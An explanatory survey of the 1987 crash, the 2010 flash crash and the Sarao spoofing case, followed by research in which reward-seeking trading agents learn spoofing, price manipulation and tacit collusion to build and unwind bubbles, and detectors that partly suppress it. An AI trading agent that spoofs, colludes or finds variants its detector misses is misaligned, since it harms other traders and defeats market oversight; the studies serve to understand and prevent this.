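On Monday 19 October, a few insurers sold nearly $400 million of futures in the first half hour. One institution began selling shares as well, in 13 batches of almost $100 million each. Between 11:40 a.m. and 2 p.m., insurers sold about $1.3 billion of futures and $900 million of shares, and the Dow fell by almost 9 per cent. It ended the day down 22.6 per cent, compared with a fall of 12.8 per cent on the worst day of the 1929 crash.

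| Date | Change in the Dow (points) | Insurers' futures sales ($ million) | Insurers' share of futures sales, market makers excluded | Insurers' share sales in New York ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | −95 | 534 | 14% | not given |
| 15 October | −57 | 968 | 19% | 257 |
| 16 October | −108 | 2,123 | 26% | 566 |
| 19 October | −508 | 4,037 | 43% | 1,748 |
| 20 October | +102 | 2,818 | 38% | 698 |

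These sales come to roughly $14 billion. The Task Force estimated that the insurers' formulas had required $20 to $30 billion, so the insurers overwhelmed the market even though they sold much less than their models required. The selling was also concentrated, with three insurers accounting for $2.8 billion of Monday's futures sales.

Selling in the futures market spread to the stock market through index arbitrage. When futures were cheaper than the shares they represented, arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the shares, which normally closes the gap. On Monday afternoon the exchange's order system slowed down and many arbitrageurs stopped. Futures then fell to 20 index points below the shares, and portfolio insurers who kept selling them got far less than they had assumed in their formulas. The gap also scared off potential buyers of shares. S&P 500 futures lost 29 per cent that day.

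On Tuesday, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures at 12:15 p.m., which cut most insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. Trading resumed just after 1 p.m., the insurers began selling again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This fits the view that their selling was driving prices, but the halt also took away the cheap futures that competed with shares for buyers, and it cleared the alarming gap between futures and share prices from traders' screens.

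The Task Force describes hedge funds, investment banks and a few pension funds that foresaw that the insurers would have to sell, and sold ahead of them, hoping to buy back at lower prices. These traders did seek a profit, and their strategy is close to the predatory trading that Brunnermeier and Pedersen modelled. By the Task Force's totals, traders of this kind sold about $2.6 billion of futures on Monday but bought $4.5 billion, and in shares they sold only about $0.4 billion more than they bought. As a group they may have softened the day's fall, but the totals don't show whether a few firms deepened it at the worst moments.

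### Markets without portfolio insurance also fell

Prices fell almost everywhere in the 1987 crash, which casts doubt on the idea that American portfolio insurance caused it. The economist Richard Roll compared 23 national markets in *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988) and found that all of them fell that month, 19 by more than a fifth. Measured in local currencies, the American fall was among the smallest, though few of the other countries had much portfolio insurance.

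The Task Force replied in one line that New York was the dominant market, so it was predictable that other markets would fall with it. The timing gives this some support. Tokyo lost only 2.5 per cent on Monday, before New York opened, and both Tokyo and London fell steeply after New York's worst day. London was already down 10 per cent by midday on Monday, but a storm had closed it on Friday, so it was catching up with New York's losses from that day. Some American mutual funds were also selling in London to get ahead of the rush to sell in the United States.

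Even so, the reply explains how a fall could spread but doesn't show that the fall would have been small without the insurers. The Dow settled between 1,900 and 2,000 in the following weeks, so roughly 70 per cent of the loss since 13 October lasted. If the insurers had only run out of buyers for a few days, prices should have recovered much more. Shares had been expensive by historical standards all summer, and the lasting part of the fall seems to reflect investors changing their minds about what shares were worth. The insurers' selling explains the speed of the crash and the wild swings on Monday and Tuesday better than it explains the new level of prices.

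In *Brady Commission Should've Stressed Market Stability*, the investor George Soros (1988) blamed trend-following more broadly. He counted portfolio insurance, indexing and technical analysis as forms of it, and argued that easy trading encourages them all. As evidence, he cited a recent one-day market fall of 6.7 per cent, for which he could find no other cause. This evidence is thin, since the fall could have had a cause he didn't know about. But his underlying point agrees with the Task Force, which blamed an "illusion of liquidity" for leading portfolio insurers to adopt strategies that needed more buyers than the market had.

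### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

In the 2010 "flash crash", prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published joint findings that September, which are now part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the central passages, and an early draft of the paper supplied part of the regulators' evidence.

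At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, on a day of unusually large price swings and worry about Europe, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to hedge shares it already owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The regulators didn't name the company, but many reports identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Waddell & Reed said it had not intended to disrupt the market.

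The company used a program set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It had once before sold 75,000 contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that also took account of price and time. That sale took more than five hours, while the one on 6 May took about twenty minutes.

The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. Longer-term investors and arbitrageurs also bought, and the arbitrageurs then sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. By about 2:41 the high-frequency firms had bought some 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, and they began to sell the excess. Over the next four minutes, E-mini prices fell by about 3 per cent.

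Buyers were now scarce, and the high-frequency firms traded mostly with one another, which the regulators' staff called "hot-potato" volume. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Prices fell another 1.7 per cent in those seconds.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's systems paused trading for five seconds to stop a cascade of automatic sales. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. By then the selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, and the program sold its remaining 40,000 by 2:51.

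Individual shares went on falling. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), an SEC official's account of the investigation, describes interviews with the firms that normally stood ready to buy. Many had automatic limits on losses, positions or the speed of price changes, and stopped trading when they hit them. Some suspected their data were wrong. Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, was down 23 per cent one minute and 36 per cent the next. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

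### Why volume was a bad guide

Tying sales to volume makes sense on an ordinary day. Heavy trading usually means that many people want to buy, so the market can absorb more sales without a large change in price. But volume also rises when the same contract trades many times without reaching anyone who wants to keep it.

A simplified calculation shows the effect on a program that sells 9 per cent of volume. Let B be the number of contracts that other people trade each minute for their own reasons. Suppose each contract the program sells then changes hands m more times among high-frequency firms. Once the pace settles, the program sells

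s = 0.09B / (1 − 0.09(1 + m))

contracts a minute. If B is 50,000 and nobody resells, the program sells about 4,900 a minute. If each contract changes hands five more times, it sells about 9,800, although no additional investor wants to own any. With nine resales the figure is 45,000. The program was treating the echo of its own sales as new demand.

The orders waiting to buy were a better measure of liquidity. Berman reports that they fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to under 50,000 by mid-afternoon and 15,000 at 2:40, then almost vanished over the next four minutes or so. Few traders could see this because the exchange published only the orders close to the current price, and those had stayed steady for most of the afternoon. The spread between the best buying and selling prices, another common measure of liquidity, stayed narrow even as the price plunged.

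### The dispute over the large sale

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, rejected the idea that its customer had set off the crash. It said the sale was a genuine hedge for a $75 billion portfolio and made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume. The customer accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, and sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. No other trader knew the full size of the order.

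The last two points deserve the most weight. If the program's sale of 35,000 contracts caused the crash, we need to explain why the market recovered while the program sold 40,000 more. Berman argues that the sale affected prices through other traders, after a delay. The early buyers bought as much as they were willing to hold and then sold, which took several minutes to show in the price. The pause at 2:45 also gave new buyers time to arrive. This account is plausible, but it makes the sale one of several causes, since the result depended on how everyone else reacted.

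The percentages are less persuasive because they compare the sale with a trading volume inflated by hot-potato trading. It is better to compare the sale with the amount that intermediaries were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts net during the four days they studied. Other buyers had to take most of the 75,000 contracts, and they wanted a large discount to buy so quickly.

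The program's design may also partly explain its low share of sales during the steepest fall. It set its selling rate from the previous minute's trading volume, so it would fall behind its 9 per cent target whenever volume was growing quickly. Even so, other traders made more than 95 per cent of the sales in those minutes.

Accounts differ on how the program sold. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller only posted offers and waited for buyers to take them, which would have put less direct pressure on the price. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the company's trades, found that about half the orders waited for buyers in this way and the rest sold immediately at the best available price. They also suggested that the usual arbitrage between E-minis and funds holding the same shares had broken down, much as it had in 1987.

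### Did high-frequency traders cause it?

In a June 2010 survey, more than 80 per cent of American retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main cause of the 2010 crash. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides by Kirilenko that cites the survey, states that high-frequency traders did not cause it.

The evidence for this comes from records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the account on each side. Kirilenko and colleagues classed an account as an intermediary if it built up no large position and its holdings kept returning to a typical level. They counted the busiest intermediaries as high-frequency traders. They then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with prices. This relationship stayed the same during the crash for high-frequency traders but changed for slower market makers.

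Even on calm days, high-frequency traders tended to buy in the same seconds that prices rose and sell as prices dropped, whereas traditional market makers tended to buy as prices fell, which softens the decline. When high-frequency traders were net buyers in a given second, the price was usually higher in the next second and stayed higher for the following 20 seconds. This was probably because they reacted to news slightly faster than others and took old offers before anyone could withdraw them.

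A firm can therefore make a crash worse without changing how it trades. If it never holds much and sells quickly when prices turn, it may do little damage on a calm day, but the same rule adds to the pressure when a large seller has exhausted demand from other buyers. Berman takes a middle view based on share trading. He found no sign that the 17 high-frequency firms he examined had directly caused a wave of selling, but they became net sellers in the 15 minutes before 2:45 and, in his words, "did ride that wave down". After 2:45 they traded much less.

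### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing the E-mini market. According to the CFTC's complaint, he used a program that placed several large sell orders a little above the current price. As the price moved, the program moved the orders with it, so they looked like heavy selling pressure but almost never traded. Sarao could sell before the price dipped and buy back afterwards.

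On 6 May 2010 Sarao ran the program for more than two hours. The CFTC calculated that the program's orders were worth $170 million to $200 million at a time and made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders in the market. The program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. Sarao made about $879,000 that day. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time already served and a year of home confinement.

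His guilty plea established that he spoofed, but not whether he helped to cause the crash. The CFTC argued that his orders contributed to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers, and it is reasonable to think that the appearance of so much selling discouraged some buyers. However, he switched the program off at about 2:40, before the worst of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. The regulators' 2010 findings didn't mention him. His orders may have made a fragile market somewhat more fragile, but nobody has shown that the crash wouldn't have happened without them.

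### Harm without a motive

The selling programs met only one of the three conditions under which a profit reward favours a worse shock, namely influence. Portfolio insurers' clients still owned shares and wanted prices to stay up. The mutual fund company gained on its futures when the market fell, but its $4.1 billion hedge covered only a small part of a $75 billion portfolio, so a crash cost it far more than it earned. Both programs followed formulas that people had written, and neither adjusted them in response to results. They are evidence that automated selling can amplify shocks by accident, but not that programs learn an incentive to cause harm.

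The institutions that sold ahead of the insurers in 1987 did have such an incentive, as did Sarao. They devised their own strategies, even when a program placed the orders.

Learning might not have made the two selling programs more dangerous. A program that learned to sell 75,000 contracts at the lowest trading cost would bear part of the cost of pushing the price down. In a market that responded to its trades, it should learn to slow down, as the company had done in its earlier sale. Its reward would still not count everyone else's losses. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled only trades at prices 60 per cent or more away from normal, so an investor whose automatic order had sold shares at half their usual price had to accept the loss.

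## Agents that learn spoofing and price manipulation

Navinder Sarao designed his program to mislead other traders. A learning agent rewarded only for profit could learn to make the same kind of trades without anyone asking it to. Several researchers have tested this by giving an agent ordinary trading actions, or the ability to move a price, and observing or calculating which strategy earns the most.

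### How a misleading order moves a price

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of offers waiting for someone to accept them. A limit order offers to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price and waits in the book. A market order trades immediately against the best offer in the book. The best bid is the highest price any buyer in the book offers, the best ask is the lowest price any seller in the book will take, and the spread is the gap between them.

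Manipulators can spread false claims on social media, but a spoofer needs only the order book, because other traders study it for clues. If many shares are waiting at the best bid and few at the best ask, traders tend to assume that good news has arrived and that the price will rise. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measure this balance as

ω = (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a)

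where V_b is the number of shares waiting at the best bid and V_a the number at the best ask. They call the book buy-heavy if ω is above one third and sell-heavy if it is below minus one third. With 600 shares on each side, ω is zero. One more buy order, for 700 shares, raises it to 700/1,900, or 0.37, and makes the book buy-heavy, even if the trader plans to cancel the order a second later.

In April 2023 records from the American stock exchange Nasdaq, trading closely followed this balance. Market orders to buy Apple shares arrived about every two seconds when the book was buy-heavy and about every 17 seconds when it was sell-heavy. A sell order for Cisco shares waiting at the best ask had an 18 per cent chance of trading within five seconds in a buy-heavy book, but only 7 per cent in a sell-heavy one. Someone who wants to sell Cisco shares therefore gains by making the book look buy-heavy.

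### Byrd's simulated exchange

Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, built an early model of a spoofer as a reward-seeking agent. Their trader moved through a small grid of possible portfolios and could choose an honest or a manipulative version of each trade. Spoofing was among the best choices in most positions. A large enough fine eliminated it, but reducing the manipulation's success rate to 50% or 10% did not. Unlike real fines, the model's fine immediately followed every manipulative trade. The researchers also supplied the manipulative actions and calculated the best strategy directly, so the model shows when spoofing pays but not whether an agent would discover it.

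In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) did not include spoofing among the learning agent's available actions. The agent traded in an open-source market simulator with 1,010 other traders. Of these, 500 placed random orders around a private estimate of the stock's value, and another 500 bought or sold when the price differed from their own estimate. The other ten were high-frequency traders that predicted short-term price movements from the order book, so a misleading order could directly distort their predictions.

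Byrd's agent used Q-learning. It observed the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether it owned the stock, whether it could buy at a good price, whether selling would meet its profit target or exceed its loss limit, and whether it had orders waiting. It had six possible actions:

- buy a set quantity immediately
- place an order to buy slightly below the current price
- sell everything it owned
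- cancel its waiting orders
- replace them with new ones near the current price
- do nothing

The agent's reward was its gain or loss in dollars whenever it sold, minus a small charge for each message it sent to the exchange. It could not sell short.

Each action is legitimate on its own, but one sequence of them is spoofing. The agent buys some stock, then places a large buy order just below the current price. The high-frequency traders read this as demand and bid the price up. The agent then sells at the higher price and cancels the order. The misleading order earns nothing itself, but Q-learning passes part of the value of a profitable sale back to earlier actions, so the table's estimated value for placing the order rises.

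To train a spoofing detector, Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and ran it in the same market. He cut the trading records into 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions, about 3 per cent of them from the spoofer, and trained neural networks to distinguish the spoofer's sequences from the rest. The network he chose gives each sequence a score between 0 and 1. Its only inputs are whether each message places or cancels an order and whether the order is to buy or sell. In testing it raised 36 false alarms and missed one spoofing sequence.

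Each learning agent trained for ten simulated market days, and Byrd then measured its results over ten more.

| Trader | Average detector score | Average daily profit | Average daily result of each slower high-frequency trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rules | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Hand-written spoofing rules | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Learning agent unable to place waiting buy orders or cancel | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
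| Learning agent with all six actions | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Same, with the detector adjusting its choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |
| Same, with the detector adjusting its reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |

Byrd reports average scores but not the share of runs in which the agent spoofed. Still, the agent with all six actions scored almost as high as the program he had written to spoof, while the agent without the actions needed to spoof scored zero. The profit of $61,764 comes from tests with misleading orders of 2,500 shares. With orders of 1,500 shares, the average profit was about $121,000.

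The agent also caused losses far larger than its profit, and its reward did not count them. The ten high-frequency traders together lost about $7 million a day, and the agent received less than 1 per cent of that. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand ordinary traders, who happened to be on the other side of the losing trades.

Ten days of training were enough because a successful spoof makes money soon after the agent places the order, and the agent can try again many times a day. Rarity makes it hard to learn to profit from crashes, but it is much less of an obstacle to learning to spoof.

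### Training an agent not to spoof

Byrd tried two ways of using the detector during training. One changes the reward for a profitable sale from r to

r′ = r(1 − Θ)

where Θ is the detector's score for the agent's last 20 actions. A sale that makes $1,000 after a sequence scoring 0.9 therefore counts as only $100. The other method leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent picks its next action. The agent normally chooses at random but favours actions with high table entries. Byrd multiplied each entry by 1 − Θ, with Θ now the score that the sequence would get if the agent took that action next.

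Both methods cut the average score by more than 90 per cent and left the agent with about a third of its profit. They also removed the unguided agent's rare but very large losses, which probably occurred when somebody accepted one of its misleading orders. A firm might welcome that, but it would still give up about $40,000 a day on average.

Byrd used the same detector to guide the agents and to score them, which weakens the low scores as evidence of honest trading. The guided agents still earned about forty times as much as the honest traders, and the slower high-frequency traders lost about fifty times as much to the guided agents as to the honest traders. The fastest high-frequency trader made about $2,000 a day alongside the honest traders but lost $11,000 to $12,000 a day alongside the guided agents. The guided agents may have spoofed occasionally, found a variant of spoofing that the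 detector didn't recognise, or found an honest use for waiting orders, which neither honest trader placed. Byrd's results don't distinguish between these explanations, and he acknowledges that the guidance can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises.

Another weakness of the reward formula is that it shrinks the gain from spoofing but never turns it into a loss. If spoofing earns a hundred times as much as honest trading and the detector scores it at 0.9, spoofing still brings ten times the reward of honest trading. A fixed penalty for each detected spoof could make it unprofitable.

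Learning agents don't find every offence available to them. In *Examining Misbehavior of Artificial Intelligence Traders in Simulated Financial Markets*, a student project supervised by Byrd, Dasgupta looked for front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of its own clients' orders. The results of an agent that could see clients' pending orders were indistinguishable from those of one that could not. The agent that could see the orders sometimes traded just before a client in the same direction, but this may have been a coincidence.

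### Why a market maker's program might spoof

Byrd observed one learning method in one simulated market, whereas Cartea and colleagues calculated the best strategy in a mathematical model, so their result covers any program that learns well enough to find that strategy. Their trader is a market maker, which posts orders to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. Its reward at each step is the change in its wealth minus αq², where q is the amount of stock it holds or owes and α is its aversion to such positions.

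The program can place small or large limit orders, place market orders or do nothing. Cartea and colleagues count it as spoofing if the program places a large order on one side of the book and an order on the other side at the next step. Suppose the program is trying to sell Cisco shares and the book is sell-heavy. An ordinary sell order has a 7 per cent chance of trading within five seconds. If the program first places a large buy order, the book becomes buy-heavy and the program's next sell order has an 18 per cent chance, but it runs a 19 per cent risk of buying more stock. With a high α, that risk outweighs the benefit, but the large buy order can be the better choice if α is low enough.

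The main theorem requires two conditions besides the pattern already seen in Cisco. In a buy-heavy book, a sell order must be more likely to trade than a buy order, and in a sell-heavy book the reverse must hold. All six Nasdaq stocks in the study met both conditions, whether the program acted every half second, every second or every five seconds. Each stock therefore has a range of α in which the best strategy includes spoofing. A narrower spread shrinks that range, and a high enough α rules out spoofing. A designer could therefore prevent spoofing with a penalty based only on the program's own holdings, but too large a penalty will make the program stop making markets.

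The theorem initially assumes that a large order always shifts the balance of the order book. For most of the stocks, the result still holds if the order fails to do this 20 to 50 per cent of the time. For Cisco and Intel, it holds with a failure rate of only 4 to 20 per cent. Cartea and colleagues also found that two such programs can learn to coordinate their spoofing.

### Profiting from a round trip

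An agent can also manipulate a price with real trades and no misleading orders. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested this in the simulated market described earlier, where large orders move the price only slightly more than small ones. The agent had to make a round trip, starting and ending with no holdings.

An invented example shows where the profit comes from. Suppose every order moves the price permanently by 10 cents, whatever its size, and the trader also gets a price 1 cent worse for each share in the order. Starting at $100, the trader buys eight shares in four orders of two, paying $100.02, $100.12, $100.22 and $100.32 a share. The price is now $100.40. The trader sells all eight shares in one order at $100.32 each and makes $1.20. If each order instead moved the price permanently by 1 cent per share, the same trades would lose 40 cents.

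Without the round-trip rule, the agent could push up the price of shares it still held and count the increase as profit. With the rule, its average profit is

−Σ f(vₜ)(vₜ₊₁ + … + v_T) − κΣvₜ²

where vₜ is the amount it buys at step t (negative for a sale), f is the lasting effect on the price and κ sets the temporary cost. The starting price has dropped out because the purchases and sales cancel. The random movements have dropped out because they average zero and the agent can't predict them. Any profit that remains on average comes from the agent's own effect on the price.

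The conventional trader in the comparison estimated the numbers in these equations from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders and then calculated the best round trip. The learning agent received only the time, the price and its own holdings, and trained on 500 round trips of 21 steps each. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested the strategies on 1,000 new price paths.

| Method | Average profit, low volatility (0.002) | Medium (0.003) | High (0.0168) |
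|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy found with the true numbers | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Conventional, 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Conventional, 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Learning agent, 500 round trips | 5 | 5 | 11 |

Profits are in ten-thousandths of the model's unit of money. With equal amounts of data, the learning agent did better at every level of volatility. The conventional trader beat it only with ten times as much data and calm prices. At medium volatility, the conventional trader's small profit with 5,000 orders was statistically significant in only 5 of 100 repetitions, about what chance would produce. It struggled because its estimates were poor. From 500 orders at that volatility, it estimated the exponent that describes how impact grows with order size as 0.79, when the true value was 0.1.

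At high volatility, the learning agent's average of 11 is not distinguishable from zero. This matters for real markets because Tsaknaki and colleagues took the high volatility figure from trading in Microsoft shares. The strategy may still make money on average at that volatility, but 1,000 trials were too few to tell.

The reward's design also makes the learning less impressive. The paper's formula credits the agent with the value of what it buys at each step, which isn't its actual cash flow. The agent learned to buy for 20 steps, and the round-trip rule then made it sell everything at the last step. When the researchers reversed the sign of the credit, it sold first instead. Both patterns earn the same on average, so the agent reached a manipulative strategy either way. But the reward pushed it to trade in one direction and the rule forced the final trade, so it may have had to learn little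 more than how gently to trade.

### From simulations to real markets

None of these studies observed a learning agent in a live market. Byrd's high-frequency traders are unusually easy victims because they keep following a fixed rule while losing hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. A real firm would change its program or switch it off. Byrd's agent could also reach the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, more than 600 times faster than its quickest victim, which should make it easier to cancel an order before anyone accepts it.

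The Nasdaq figures are better evidence that real traders respond to the order book. But most of the large orders in those records were presumably genuine, and traders may respond less to an order that looks like a spoof. The strongest evidence that spoofing works on real traders comes from human spoofers such as Sarao. A study of the Korea Exchange, cited by Byrd and by Cartea and colleagues, found that spoofers there made substantial extra profits.

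Learning by trial and error with real money is expensive because an agent acts largely at random early in training. Even after training, Byrd's unguided agent still had occasional catastrophic losses. A firm would probably train its agent in a simulator first. The agent can learn spoofing in a simulator that responds to its orders, but not in one that only replays old prices. Firms have good reason to build the responsive kind, since it also shows what honest trades will cost.

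Surveillance is another obstacle. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) say spoofing is very hard to detect among the vast number of changes in an order book, but note that authorities have successfully prosecuted many traders. According to Byrd, the CFTC filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one with a record $920 million settlement. Public market data don't show which orders come from the same trader, so outsiders can't follow one trader's sequence of orders as Byrd's detector does. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) work on real-time detection for cryptocurrency exchanges, using a network that predicts price movements from the size and position of new orders.

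### Spoofing without intent

American law defines spoofing as placing an order to buy or sell while intending to cancel it before it trades. Under the CFTC's guidance, reckless trading does not count as spoofing. Byrd concludes that a learning agent's inadvertent spoofing may not currently be a violation.

In the model of Cartea and colleagues, the program sometimes does better if its misleading order trades, because it then holds extra stock that it can quickly sell into the demand it has created. In their example for Amazon shares, spoofing was the best strategy only in cases of this kind. These cases add a further difficulty, because even a human who placed such an order would not clearly intend to cancel it, although it misleads other traders in the same way. In *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, which presents a later version of the model, García Arenas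 (2025) uses "spoofing" only for cases where the trader prefers the misleading order to go unfilled, and "quote-based manipulation" for the wider group.

That preference could stand in for intent if the law accepted a substitute for a state of mind. An investigator with access to the program could test for it by comparing the program's expected reward if the order trades with its expected reward if it doesn't. This test would still miss the Amazon cases.

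Rules about testing avoid the question of intent. European rules require firms to test their trading programs to ensure that the programs don't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets. Byrd suggests that regulators could recommend or require detectors like his. An alert from a detector might also help prosecutors, since a firm that kept running the program afterward would struggle to claim that the spoofing was inadvertent. But a test can find only the patterns it is designed to detect, and only if those patterns can be profitable in the simulated market.

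### When a false price could lead to a crash

Manipulation can happen without a crash, and none of these studies produced one. Byrd's agent took money from ten fast traders. In the model of Cartea and colleagues, spoofing makes an order more likely to be filled but doesn't change the asset's underlying value. A false price that lasts a few seconds may cost its victims money without doing wider damage.

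Manipulation can do more damage if other traders have rules to sell after a fall. In the earlier portfolio insurance example, which uses invented figures, each 1 per cent fall causes a further fall of 0.6 per cent, so a manipulator who pushes the price down by 0.5 per cent causes a total fall of 1.25 per cent. Spoofing may also leave a market less able to absorb a shock. Cartea and colleagues cite a 2019 study of the Taiwan Futures Exchange, which found that spoofing made prices more volatile and widened the spread.

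Byrd's agent can profit only from stock it owns, so it would lose money if the price collapsed before it sold. Its reward favours small price rises that it can cause repeatedly, and any crash that followed would be an accident.

An agent with a bet outside the market has a different incentive. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated a trader whose profit also depended on a benchmark, a reference price calculated from market trades. Some of the trader's strategies came from reinforcement learning. The manipulator made less money in the market itself but gained much more from the benchmark, at the expense of whoever held the opposite side. Similarly, in the earlier worked example, selling into a thin market costs money but makes a bet on a crash more valuable. If the outside bet paid more the further the price fell, and other traders' automatic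 selling extended the fall, the agent would gain from the resulting crash as well as from the drop its own trades caused.

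## Planning agents that build bubbles and sell out of them together

Several agents that buy at the same time can move a price much further than a single manipulator using only its own money, as long as none of them sells too early. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2026) simulated a market in which learning agents drove a price away from what the asset was worth and then unwound their positions together. Nobody programmed the agents to cooperate, and they did not communicate. This simulation is the closest simulated example of agents making a shock larger because doing so is profitable.

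### Who trades in the simulated market

The learning agents are informed speculators. They know what is happening to the asset's value, and there are few enough of them that each can move the price. They trade against positive-feedback investors, who follow trends. The market also has arbitrageurs, who would normally push the price back by selling when it is too high and buying when it is too low, but constraints in this model stop them from correcting every error. A real arbitrageur might be unable to borrow enough money or be close to a limit on losses.

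The speculators in De Long and colleagues' model also profited from feedback investors, but they understood the market from the start. The newer paper examines whether programs can learn such a strategy, and whether several of them can keep to it when each has a reason to deviate.

### One rise and fall

In the typical path Goldstein describes, the asset's value rises, the agents all buy and push the price above the new value, and the followers' buying raises it further. The agents then sell, and the price falls back to the asset's value. In slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) calls the last stage a "crash-like reversal".

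A small model with invented numbers shows where the money comes from. Let the price on day t be

pₜ = vₜ + λ(Xₜ + Fₜ)

where v is the asset's value, X is what the agents hold, F is what the followers hold, and λ is the price rise needed to make everyone else part with one more unit. If arbitrageurs had unlimited money, λ would be close to zero. The followers hold b units for every dollar by which the price rose the day before:

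Fₜ = b(pₜ₋₁ − pₜ₋₂)

Suppose λ is 0.1, b is 8, and the value rises from $100 to $102 on day 1. The agents buy 40 units that day and sell them all on day 2.

| Day | Value | Agents' holdings | Price with the agents | Price without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 0 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| 1 | $102 | 40 | $106.00 | $102.00 |
| 2 | $102 | 0 | $106.80 | $103.60 |
| 3 | $102 | 0 | $102.64 | $103.28 |
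| 4 | $102 | 0 | $98.67 | $101.74 |
| 5 | $102 | 0 | $98.83 | $100.77 |

The agents pay $4 more than the asset is worth and still make $32, because the price jump on day 1 brings in followers who want to buy 48 units on day 2. When the price drops, the followers sell and push it below the asset's value. Without the agents, the followers would have caused a small bubble, with the price falling less than $3 from its peak. The agents turn it into a large bubble, and the price falls by about $8.

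The same strategy works in reverse. After bad news, the agents can sell together, let the followers' selling deepen the fall, and buy back at lower prices. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this a negative bubble. It resembles the predatory trading that Brunnermeier and Pedersen modelled, except that the agents exploit investors who follow prices rather than a fund that has to sell.

All three conditions set out earlier hold here. The agents gain from the reversal, have enough influence to cause it, and get feedback because the simulated market responds to their trades.

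### From reacting to planning

Goldstein calls ordinary Q-learning "reactive" because the agent only adjusts to past outcomes. It has no separate model of where its trades lead. The same three economists used ordinary Q-learning in an earlier paper on collusion, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025).

That makes it hard for agents to learn to build a bubble. Buying at $106 pays only if the other agents buy on the same day and nobody sells first, so most early attempts will lose money. In the simulation, reactive agents did not produce the amplified rise and fall in price.

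The planning version, which Goldstein also calls coupled Q-learning, gives the agent extra structure for anticipating what will happen next. It can take into account how a purchase today changes the situation in which it will trade tomorrow. One textbook way to build such foresight is to have the agent estimate P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and then calculate

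Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, and the sum runs over all the situations that might follow. Such an agent could learn from a few small price rises that rises attract buyers, and use that knowledge to evaluate a sequence of trades it has never made.

### Cooperation through prices alone

The planning agents' cooperation builds on a simpler form that reactive agents achieved in the collusion paper. In that market, a few informed speculators trade alongside a market maker, noise traders (who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to value) and long-term investors who ignore news about value. If the speculators compete hard, their own buying uses up most of the profit. They would all earn more by trading cautiously.

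Suppose two agents know that an asset is worth $10 more than its price, and each unit that either of them buys raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 3⅓ units and makes about $11.10. If each buys only 2½ units, each makes $12.50. The price then ends up $5 below the true value instead of $3.33 below, so other people learn less from it. But either agent could cheat by buying 3¾ units while the other still buys 2½. The cheater would make about $14.10 and the other about $9.40.

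A price-trigger strategy makes cheating costly. The agents can't see each other's orders, but they can see the price, which should rise by $5 if both hold back and by $6.25 if one cheats. Each agent trades cautiously until the price rises by more than, say, $5.75, and then trades aggressively for a while, which lowers everyone's profit. The collusion paper compares this with a mechanism that the economists Green and Porter described in 1984 for companies in a cartel.

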